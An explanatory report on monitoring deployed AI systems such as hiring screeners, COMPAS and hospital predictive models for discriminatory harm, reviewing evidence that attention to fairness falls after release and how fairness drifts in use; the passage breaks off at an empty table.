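# Oversight of deployed AI systems for discriminatory harm, and why attention to fairness falls after release

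## What fairness oversight of a deployed AI system involves

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use AI systems to help decide whom to interview, lend to, treat or release. These systems can produce worse results for one group than for another even if nobody intended it. If the groups differ by a protected characteristic (an attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination), the disparity in results may be unlawful as well as unfair. Many developers therefore test for such disparities before release, which is when a system is first used on real people or cases.

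Post-deployment oversight is everything people do after a system's release to find, report and correct its harmful effects. It includes monitoring, which means measuring the system repeatedly while it is in use, and audits, which are bounded examinations against stated criteria. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that machine-learning evaluation happens mainly before release, on historical data and benchmarks, although many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only afterwards.

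### A screening tool from design to daily use

A tool that screens job applicants illustrates what oversight involves. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a guide for organisations that buy such tools, describes the common type as software that scores each applicant on their CV and personal statement, usually through keyword searches based on criteria the employer has set. More elaborate tools compare an applicant's skills and past placements with a job description or historical hiring data, and produce a ranking or a label such as "high fit". In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, recruiters may override the ranking but still use it as a primary input to their shortlist.

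Bias can enter while the developer is building the tool. A model that learns from past hiring records is likely to repeat the preferences in them at scale. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of AI practitioners, cites the case of Amazon, which discontinued a recruitment tool that systematically discriminated against women in male-dominated roles. A tool may also mark applicants down for gaps in employment, which disadvantages parents, carers and people with disabilities or long-term illnesses the most.

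Before buying, the employer can ask the supplier for a bias audit. In one of the UK government's illustrations, an audit by sex, ethnicity, age and disability shows that the tool may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The employer still buys it, but manually reviews everyone who declares a disability and has the supplier promise a new audit every six months. The next step is a pilot with the employer's own applicants, because a model can perform differently in a new setting. In another illustration, performance drops by 20% at this stage, apparently because of how the employer labelled its data.

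Once the tool is live, the guide recommends regular performance tests, repeated bias audits and a way for applicants and staff to report problems. In one example, a supplier audits a job-description tool after an update, finds that fewer women are applying, and withdraws the update until it can find the cause. The guide's examples are invented, so they show what the government thinks employers should do but not how many do it.

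The company that supplies the tool is its provider, and the employer that uses it on applicants is its deployer. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An employer that builds a screening tool for itself can therefore be both. The applicants are the affected persons, and they may not know that the tool exists. In the UK, the outside regulators are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for equality law.

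When the work is divided like this, each side can assume that the other is doing it. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited consenting organisations that develop or provide recruitment tools. Some had tried to pass all responsibility for legal compliance to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts, according to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The ICO later gathered evidence from more than 30 employers and found that many did not realise they were using automated decision-making, and so had no safeguards such as bias monitoring in place, according to *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026).

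### Diversity and inclusion in AI

Fairness is distinct from diversity and inclusion, though writers on this subject often discuss them together. Zowghi and da Rimini (2023), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, define diversity as the representation of differences in people's attributes within a group or society. They define inclusion as proactively involving and representing the people who matter most to a system, both those it affects and those who affect it. Their definition has five pillars: humans, data, process, system and governance.

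For the screening tool, the human pillar covers who builds it and whether jobseekers from different backgrounds have a say. The data pillar covers whose CVs the developer trained it on. The process pillar covers the phases before, during and after development, and the last phase includes deployment, monitoring and later changes. The system pillar requires tests in the setting where the employer uses the tool. The governance pillar covers the structures and rules within a team, firm or industry that keep the other four pillars in line with law and policy.

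Two of Zowghi and da Rimini's guidelines deal directly with systems after release. People should have accessible ways to report harm, anonymously if they wish. Organisations should also watch for changes in the setting where a system is used, including new groups of users whom it may treat differently. For instance, a medical system trained in large city hospitals may not work as intended in a small rural one.

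Zowghi and da Rimini set AI fairness aside as a separate topic from diversity and inclusion, which concern who is represented and involved. Statistical fairness concerns how results differ between groups. Either can be achieved without the other. For example, a varied team that consulted widely can still release a tool that rejects older applicants too often. The distinction matters for the evidence on declining attention because the practitioner survey covered diversity and inclusion and did not measure results.

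### Three ways to measure a gap

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on a chosen measure. Suppose the screening tool advances or rejects each applicant, and someone later learns who was suitable for the job. (Employers rarely learn this about the people they reject.) The figures here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, suitable | 40 | 16 |
| Advanced, unsuitable | 10 | 4 |
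| Rejected, suitable | 10 | 16 |
| Rejected, unsuitable | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool advances:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{applicants advanced}}{\text{all applicants}}$$

If a tool selects 50% of the people in group A and 20% of those in group B, the gap is 30 percentage points. Many of the providers in the ICO's audits used the four-fifths rule as a minimum, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate is only 40% of group A's, so this tool would fail.

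The false positive rate is the share of true negatives, here the unsuitable applicants, that the tool wrongly marks as positive:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{false positives} + \text{true negatives}}$$

The false positive rate is 20% in group A (10/50) and about 6% in group B (4/68). In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant. The harm lies in the false negative rate, the share of suitable people whom the tool rejects, which is 20% in group A (10/50) and 50% in group B (16/32). In a criminal court, false positives do the harm, because a "positive" is a prediction that someone will reoffend.

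Calibration by group means that a given score carries the same likelihood of the outcome whichever group a person belongs to. Write *S* for the score, *Y* = 1 for a suitable applicant and *R* for the group. Then, for every score *s*:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=B)$$

The invented tool gives only two scores and passes the test at both. Of the people it advances, 80% are suitable in each group (40/50 and 16/20). Of those it rejects, 20% are suitable in each group (10/50 and 16/80). A recruiter could truthfully call the tool equally reliable for everyone, even though it is two and a half times as likely to reject a suitable applicant from group B as one from group A.

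### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public over COMPAS, Northpointe's software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American newsroom ProPublica, compares defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with whether they reoffended over the next two years. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treated any score above 4 as higher risk. These are its results for Black and white defendants.

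| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-scored who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared error rates and concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe argued that COMPAS was fair because its positive predictive value, the share of higher-scored people who did reoffend, was roughly equal for Black and white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis showed that the scores were well calibrated.

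ProPublica and Northpointe both had their arithmetic right, but they were answering questions that matter to different people. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, and that likelihood was much the same for both races. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica made this point in its reply to Northpointe, contrasting the test's customers, mainly judges, with the people it wrongly classified.

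No adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied everyone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation, in which *p* is the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

The formula follows from counting. The correctly flagged people are a fraction 1 − FNR of all who reoffend. Multiplying their number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the number who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so their false positive rates can match only if their base rates do. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so *p*/(1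 − *p*) was about 1.06 and 0.65. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 too. Similarly, Kleinberg and colleagues showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a calibrated score cannot give both groups the same average score among people who reoffend and also the same average score among people who do not, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the combined finding the impossibility theorem of fairness.

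*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year sample inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. It is harder to correct for the difference between a new arrest and a new crime. If police arrest one group more readily, the base rates and every measure that uses them are skewed.

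Whoever monitors a system should choose the fairness measure, the groups to compare and the size of gap that calls for action before looking at the results. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how the same auditing software confirmed ProPublica's claim under one definition of fairness and Northpointe's under another. An employer free to choose the measure afterwards could publish the calibration figures for the invented screening tool and leave out the selection rates. The choice also depends on the setting. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

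### Forms of oversight after release

Oversight of a system in use takes five main forms, which organisations can combine.

- Internal monitoring is repeated measurement by the provider or the deployer. Internal teams usually have the fullest access to the model and its training data. Most providers in the ICO's audits repeated their bias tests periodically or before changing a tool.
- Audits may come from the owner, a hired firm, a regulator or independent researchers. Outside researchers can typically only feed a system inputs and study what comes out.
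- Complaints come from applicants and staff. The UK government advises that a reporting channel should at least let people describe the problem, rate its severity and state whether it stopped an applicant from progressing. A rejected applicant sees one decision, however, and cannot tell from it whether the selection rates differ.
- Incident reports record particular failures so that the provider or an authority can act on them. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and damage to property, and also breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which can include discrimination.
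- Enforcement is the work of regulators and courts, under legal duties that vary by country. Much of what regulators do stops short of it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, its report on employers' use of automated decisions, came out of voluntary engagement, with no audit or investigation. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making such decisions about candidates, and they agreed to act on its recommendations, as Business News Wales reported in *ICO report highlights safeguards for automated decision making in hiring process*.

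## Evidence that attention to fairness falls after release

The claim that attention to fairness falls after release can mean that organisations do less about fairness once a system is in use than they did while building it, or that they do less today than they did a few years ago. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. One is a survey of practitioners that compares stages in a system's life. The other two examine published documents and follow companies over time. The researchers did not observe how anyone monitors a deployed system in any of the three studies, so each supports the claim only indirectly.

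### The survey of 61 practitioners

For *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, Sidra Malik, Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, surveyed 61 people who develop, manage or govern AI systems. They recruited respondents through professional associations, mailing lists and LinkedIn, and collected anonymous answers between October and December 2024. The 25 questions covered the respondents' backgrounds, their organisations' current practices, the effects they saw in diversity and inclusion, and the obstacles to it.

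Of the respondents, 59% reported diversity and inclusion work before and during development, and 41% reported it after development, which includes deployment and monitoring. Another 15% said their organisations did no such work at any stage, and 10% did not know. Malik and colleagues call the difference between 59% and 41% a decline and take it as a sign that ongoing oversight is lacking.

With 61 respondents, those shares are about 36 and 25 people. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from roughly 47% to 70% for the earlier stages and from 30% to 53% for the later one. The overlap does not settle whether the difference is real, because the same people answered for both stages. The right comparison is between the number of people who named only the earlier stages and the number who named only the later one. If the stage made no difference, these two numbers should be about equal.

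The paper does not give that breakdown, but the published shares limit what it can be. Nine people reported no work at all and six were unsure, so presumably these 15 named neither stage. The other 46 gave 36 answers for the earlier stages and 25 for the later one, so between 15 and 25 people must have named both. The table shows these two extremes, with the probability that a split at least as uneven would arise by chance.

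| | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Named both stages | 15 | 25 |
| Named only the earlier stages | 21 | 11 |
| Named only the later stage | 10 | 0 |
| Probability by chance (two-sided sign test) | 7% | 0.1% |

The evidence that the difference is not due to chance is therefore somewhere between suggestive and strong. The sample is a bigger problem. Participation was voluntary, which may have attracted people with firm views on diversity, and some respondents may have described their employers too favourably. About 77% worked in development roles, and just over half had between one and five years' experience. Developers who hand a system over at launch may not see what happens to it afterwards, so part of the reported drop could reflect how little they knew about that stage. Of all respondents, 30% could not say how their organisation evaluates inclusiveness,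 and most of those who couldn't were early in their careers.

Another, simpler possible explanation for the gap is that some organisations had not yet released a system, so they had no later stage to report on. Nearly half the respondents worked in science and research, where some systems never go into service, and 38% worked in firms of 50 people or fewer. The survey did not follow any system from development into use, so it cannot distinguish organisations that stopped paying attention from those that had no released system to monitor.

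Answers to its other questions fit a decline less well. About half the respondents (51%) said their organisations use ongoing monitoring to evaluate the inclusiveness of AI systems, while 46% named feedback loops, 23% external reviews and 21% regular audits. About 31 people therefore reported ongoing monitoring, roughly six more than the 41% of respondents who reported any diversity and inclusion work after development. Some of them may have meant monitoring during development, and others may not count monitoring as diversity work. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems for bias. It also counts respondents rather than organisations, and several respondents may have had the same employer.

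Even so, when asked about obstacles to inclusive systems, 38% of the respondents chose insufficient monitoring and auditing. More (57%) chose the difficulty of recognising and reducing unconscious bias, which can hamper a team at any stage.

### What AI companies publish research about

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at research papers instead of practitioners' answers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or from one of six American universities.

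They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", and kept about half of the papers. They used a language model from OpenAI to select those that concerned safety or reliability, leaving 1,178 papers, 795 of them academic and 383 corporate. They also had the model assign each paper to one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract, and give a reason for each choice. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

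Corporate research was concentrated in alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and in testing and evaluation, and both categories grew quickly. Ethics and bias was far more prominent in university research, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies' attention to bias has waned. They also had two language models estimate how much of the testing research dealt substantively with problems after deployment. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, but both models left a large portion of the papers unclassified.

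The study's best-known figures are that, after adjustment for authorship, 4% of corporate papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of academic papers (217 of 3,578) dealt with high-risk uses and problems. These figures come from a separate keyword search across all the generative AI papers, including those outside safety. The search covered eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, but not discrimination. Hiring comes under commercial uses, together with advertising and marketing, and companies produced only about five papers on commercial uses in just over five years.

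These percentages also depend on the search terms. The medical terms listed are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss an abstract that mentions only patients and diagnoses. The gap between 4% and 6% is between companies and universities, so it does not show whether either group's interest fell over time or after a release.

The sorting by language model has weaknesses of its own:

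- Each paper has only one label. A paper that tests a model for racial bias could reasonably go under testing or under ethics and bias, and the choice affects which category appears to grow. The researchers found that the model had filed several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, under alignment and other headings. Their own scheme lists sycophancy under risks after deployment.
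- The categories do not divide cleanly by stage. Alignment is defined as work before deployment, whereas a paper on ethics and bias may concern either stage. A fall in bias research is therefore not the same as a fall in research on deployed systems.
- Nobody can easily repeat or check the labelling. The paper gives the classifier as o3-mini in some places and as o4-mini or GPT-4o-mini in others, and it reports no comparison with labels assigned by people. Another 92 papers had no abstract at all.

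Published research is an imperfect guide to what a company does. A company can study bias in its products without publishing the results, or publish research on bias without changing its products. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the lab was holding back research for competitive reasons. Their study still supports the conclusion that outsiders had little published corporate research on deployed systems to learn from.

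### What developers report about their own models

The most detailed evidence on change over time comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper examines foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers release without a particular application in mind. It draws on 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, such as papers and public leaderboards. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, and the models' own developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer evaluated its own model alongside other companies' models.

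Annotators scored how thoroughly each source reported evaluations of seven kinds of social impact, using a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means the source reports no evaluation, and a 1 means it makes only a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias. A 2 means it gives concrete results but little explanation of the method, and a 3 means it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation. The scores are fairly reliable. On 390 items that two people scored independently, they agreed exactly 85% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time.

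First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average and third-party ones 2.64. The gap remained in nearly every category when Reuel and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for country, provider and year. But they included release reports whether or not the reports mentioned bias, and scored those that didn't as 0. They found third-party sources by searching for terms such as "bias" and "stereotype", so those sources were included because they contain an evaluation. Adjusting for country or year can't remove this difference in how the sources were selected.

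Of the 186 release reports, 125 (67%) contained no evaluation of bias. The average score for bias was 0.70 across all 186 reports, but about 2.1 among the 61 that included one. Developers who published a bias evaluation usually gave concrete results, so the low overall average is mostly due to those who published none.

The researchers also give average scores by quarter. The average for bias was 1.4 in the second quarter of 2022 and 1.5 in the third. It had fallen to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Some of those quarters contain only four or five models, so the table combines the published figures into longer periods. The table also includes performance disparity, which means that a model works less well for some groups than for others. This category is closer to a fairness gap than the bias category, which mainly concerns stereotypes and harmful associations.

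| Models released in | Number of models | Average score, bias | Average score, performance disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 6 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Second half of 2022 | 11 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| First half of 2023 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Second half of 2023 | 23 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| First half of 2024 | 33 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Second half of 2024 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| First half of 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
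| Third quarter of 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.82 |

Reporting on bias held at around 0.8 to 0.9 for two years from 2022, dropped by about two thirds in the middle of 2024 and stayed low for a year. The recovery in late 2025 is based on 11 models, and four fully detailed reports would be enough to produce it. Reporting on performance disparity was never high, but it shows no comparable fall.

Part of the drop could come from a change in who was releasing models, since the number of releases grew and many developers in the sample reported nothing about bias for any of their models. But the researchers also compared successive releases from the same company, which is better evidence of a real decline than the overall average because the developer stays the same. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the data. The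 researchers describe similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

All of this measures reporting, not monitoring. A score of 0 means the developer published no evaluation, though it may still have run one. A score of 3 means the description is thorough, but the researchers did not judge the evaluation's quality. They also did not look at the products and services that other companies build on these models, which may screen job applicants or summarise patients' records.

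One part of the study does concern what developers do after release. Of the 1,493 first-party results in the data, 191 (13%) were published later than the model was. These tended to be more complete than results published at release. Declining attention would produce the opposite, but developers may write a separate report only when they have something substantial to say. The later results can also come long after release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its own fairness results for the model a year and a half later. By then, many organisations that might have used the results to choose a model had already chosen.

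### The developers' own account

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who build, evaluate or govern models. Five worked for companies, two for non-profit organisations, two in universities and one in civil society. A model designer at an American company said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority at present, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". An academic gave a more technical explanation, saying that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it do not exist. Political pressure is only one possible reason for organisations to behave this way.

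The designer's remark is valuable because people rarely say such things, even anonymously. But it is one person's account, and "downplay" could mean doing less about bias or only talking about it less. In the second case, reporting on bias would have fallen more than work on it.

The interviews also provide limited confirmation of the trend. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show participants the charts before asking why the trends were occurring, so the answers are not independent evidence of a decline. The researchers found the ten participants, all in North America or Europe, through professional contacts and further referrals.

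### Studies that find neglect earlier on

Two other studies suggest that the problem may lie somewhere other than release. In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) reviewed industry writing on fairness outside academic journals, such as reports, guidelines and blog posts. They ran four web searches in July 2025, took the top 100 results from each, and narrowed these to 65 documents. They then coded 686 short passages from those documents by topic.

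Among the passages on how to handle fairness in practice, the largest group (55) concerned model training and techniques for reducing bias, followed by monitoring and evaluation (31) and data collection and preparation (30). Almost as many documents discussed monitoring (22) as training (23). Nguyen and colleagues found that the neglected stages were the early ones, when a team decides what the system should do and who is accountable for it. They describe the general approach as reactive, with most attention going to fairness during or after development.

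This finding is compatible with the practitioner survey, though the two appear to conflict, because the review counted what people write about, much of which is advice rather than a description of practice. One passage coded as monitoring, for example, is an instruction to keep a system's automatically generated logs for a specified period. Advice to monitor is common, but only a minority of the survey's respondents reported doing anything on diversity and inclusion after development. The review does rule out the explanation that nobody has told organisations to keep monitoring.

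The same research group interviewed 26 software practitioners, whose projects covered 23 countries, for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025). They recognised that fairness matters but often put it behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. The practitioners reported problems from the start of a project, including unrepresentative data, unclear definitions of fairness and too little time. Practices for checking fairness varied widely between projects.

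If Boufaied and colleagues are right, a team that never settled on a definition of fairness has nothing definite to monitor after release. An outsider would see a lack of oversight in the deployed system, although attention to fairness had been low throughout. Requiring such a team to monitor fairness would achieve little until it had decided what to measure and collected the necessary data.

### How many hospitals check for bias

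American hospitals provide the best figures on how many organisations check the AI they use. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association's IT survey of all US hospitals has included questions on predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of readmission. Unlike the practitioner survey, it covers deployers, and its sample is much larger. ASTP, the technology policy office of the US health department, analyses the results and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 (ASTP, 2025).

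The share of hospitals that check their models depends on how strictly checking is defined. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports the share of hospitals using predictive AI that did each kind of check at all. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) counts only hospitals that did it for most or all of their models. Both use data from the 2024 survey.

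| Check | Did it at all | Did it for most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 82% | 66% |
| Evaluated bias | 74% | 53% |
| Monitored after deployment | 79% | 53% |

On the stricter count, almost half of the hospitals using predictive models did not check most of them for bias. But the figures show no sign of a drop after deployment, since as many hospitals monitored most of their models as evaluated most of them for bias. About 47% of hospitals did all three checks for most or all models, 33% did none of the three, and only about a fifth fell in between. Hospitals seem to differ mainly in whether they check their models, and less in the stage at which they do so.

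The survey asked about monitoring after deployment and about bias separately, so the share of hospitals that monitor deployed models for bias, the figure that matters most for discrimination, is unknown. It could be well below 53%, because a hospital that tracks a model's overall accuracy counts as monitoring it even if nobody compares the results for Black and white patients. The answers are also self-reported, and about half of the hospitals did not respond, though the researchers weighted the answers to compensate.

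Hospitals seem to have become more likely to check their predictive models for bias. In the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy using their own data, as MedTech Dive reported, and 44% had assessed them for bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, still cites the 44% figure. That figure is probably best compared with the stricter count for 2024, because Everson and colleagues describe the 2023 result as the share of hospitals that evaluated their models consistently. By that measure, the share checking for bias rose from 44% to 53% in a year. Comparing the 44% with the looser figure of 74% would make the increase look more than three times as large. In 2023, well-resourced hospital systems evaluated their models significantly more often than rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas,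 so patients in poorer places were the least likely to benefit.

### What the studies establish together

The best-supported finding is that for about a year from the middle of 2024, developers of general-purpose models published much less about bias at release than they had before. This decline occurred within individual companies as well as in the average. In the practitioner survey, people working in AI reported less diversity and inclusion activity after development than before it, but the sample was too small and self-selected to show how large the difference is across the industry. The studies' results point in the same direction, but they measured different things, so their numbers can't be used to confirm one another.

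The claim that organisations check a given system for unfairness less and less after releasing it is still an inference, because none of these researchers tested it directly. Doing so would mean choosing a set of systems before release, recording which fairness measurements each organisation made, and checking at intervals whether anyone had repeated them. The hospital figures suggest that such a study would find no decline for many systems, because nobody had measured their fairness in the first place.

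## How a system that passed its tests can become unfair in use

A test before release measures the fairness gap for one set of people, with one version of the system, before anyone acts on its output. All of this changes once the system is in use, and the gap may widen or narrow. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) defines fairness drift as a model's performance changing by different amounts in different groups.

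### When people or circumstances change

The people a system assesses may change. Suppose a model flags 80% of the benefit applications that contain errors and 10% of those that don't, in each of two groups. If 30% of the applications in both groups contain errors, the model flags 31% of each group. If that share then rises to 50% in one group, the model flags 45% of that group, even though the model and its error rates haven't changed. The share of flags that are correct, initially 77% in both groups, also rises to 89% in the group that changed.

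*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives a general proof that some fairness measures still hold after this kind of change and others do not. If the people with a given outcome in each group still resemble those who had it before, equal error rates stay equal, but equal selection rates may not.

A system can also become unfair when its deployer starts using it on new people. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged went on to experience either. In February 2021 the hospital began using it on a much broader range of patients, and the figure fell to one in 136, though it stayed at about one in 22 among the original patients. Davis and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but if most of the new patients had belonged to one group,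 that group would have received most of the extra false alarms.

The link between a system's inputs and the outcome can also change. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which determine each owner's property tax. The county reassesses each area every three years and keeps the values fixed in between. If a home's price doubles in that time, its assessment as a share of the price falls by half, compared with a fifth for a home whose price rises by a quarter.

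In the county's southern suburbs, house prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. Homes there had been over-assessed, so the increases made the tax fairer. In 2017, the assessment of a typical home, as a share of its price, was about 27% lower than that of a home half as expensive. The difference shrank to about 23% before the county changed any assessed values.

In 2023 the county introduced in these suburbs a machine-learning model that valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached. Prices stalled where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. In Chicago, prices kept rising in the fast-rising neighbourhoods, so the same model's values there were too low.

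Changes in the economy could affect lending in a similar way. In a simulation for *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in selection rates ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points, and the gap in true positive rates from 1 to 8. The swings were largest in a simulated recession, when employment information became more predictive.

### When someone changes the system

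Developers usually update a model to improve its overall results, which depend mostly on the largest group. For example, a model might misjudge 180 of 900 men and 20 of 100 women, an error rate of 20% for both groups. An update then cuts the errors for men to 120 but raises those for women to 25. The overall error rate falls to 14.5%, so the update looks like a success, but the rate is now 13% for men and 25% for women.

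An operator can create a gap in error rates between groups without changing the model, by moving the score at which the system flags someone. Suppose each of two groups contains 1,000 people the system should not flag. In each group, 50 of them score above 0.7. Another 50 in the first group and 150 in the second score between 0.5 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate is 5% in both groups. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the rates rise to 10% and 20%. Operators may have practical reasons to do this, as UK police did when they reversed a stricter setting for facial recognition searches.

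### When people act on the output

Staff may trust a system's output more for some people than for others. If a system flags 100 people in each of two groups, and caseworkers dismiss 40 of the flags in the first group but only 10 in the second, they investigate 60 people in the first and 90 in the second. A test of the system's output would find no gap. Uneven adoption can also lead to unequal outcomes, as in a study of Airbnb's pricing tool that Liu cites. The tool narrowed the revenue gap between the Black and white hosts who used it, but Black hosts were less likely to adopt it, so the overall gap widened.

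Decisions also shape the data that developers later use to retrain a model. Take two districts that each have 1,000 benefit recipients, 5% of whom have made an error. Investigators check 300 people in the poorer district and find 15 errors, then check 100 in the richer one and find 5. A model trained on these 20 errors would rate the poorer district three times as risky. If the city divides its next 400 checks in proportion to those ratings, it will check 300 and 100 people again and get the same result, which will seem to confirm the model. If it makes all 400 checks in the district rated riskier, it will find 20 errors there and none in the other.

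Dividing the errors by the number of checks would show the same 5% rate in both districts, but only while the city still checks people in both and records whom it checked. A Dutch data protection officer saw the danger in fraud projects that targeted poor neighbourhoods. "We will find fraud here because we have looked," the officer wrote, as quoted in *Automating Distrust*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

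Feedback can also make a high-risk group look safer than it is. Suppose a hospital model correctly identifies 100 patients in each of two groups who would return to hospital without extra care. That care prevents 60 of the returns in the first group and 20 in the second. The records now show 40 returns in the first group and 80 in the second, so a model retrained on them will underestimate the first group's risk. If the hospital allocates care by the new scores, that group may lose the care that was working. Davis and colleagues list this kind of misleading feedback among the open problems in maintaining medical models.

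### Ten years of drift in models for surgical patients

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on fairness drift, drawn from 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The researchers used cases from 2013 to train three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then evaluated the predictions for each quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with white patients and women with men. The models did not use race as an input.

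The researchers compared two versions of each model. They left one as it was in 2013 and recalibrated the other, adjusting its predicted risks to fit recent results, whenever its calibration worsened for patients as a whole. Over the ten years they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The models were built for research, so staff reactions and feedback from the models' own predictions cannot explain any drift.

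Some gaps existed from the start. The table shows them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the model flagged in advance.

| Model | Accuracy, Black minus white | Accuracy, women minus men | Sensitivity, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.7) | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) |
| Readmission | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | 9.6 (8.0 to 11.3) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) |
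| Pneumonia | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) | 9.0 (7.8 to 10.2) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |

All three models were more accurate for women, partly because women had fewer complications and a model is usually right when it predicts that a rare event won't happen. But the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of complications in women than in men. The intervals for sensitivity are wide because more than 90% of the patients were men.

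Accuracy then fell in all three models. The main changes in the gaps were as follows.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
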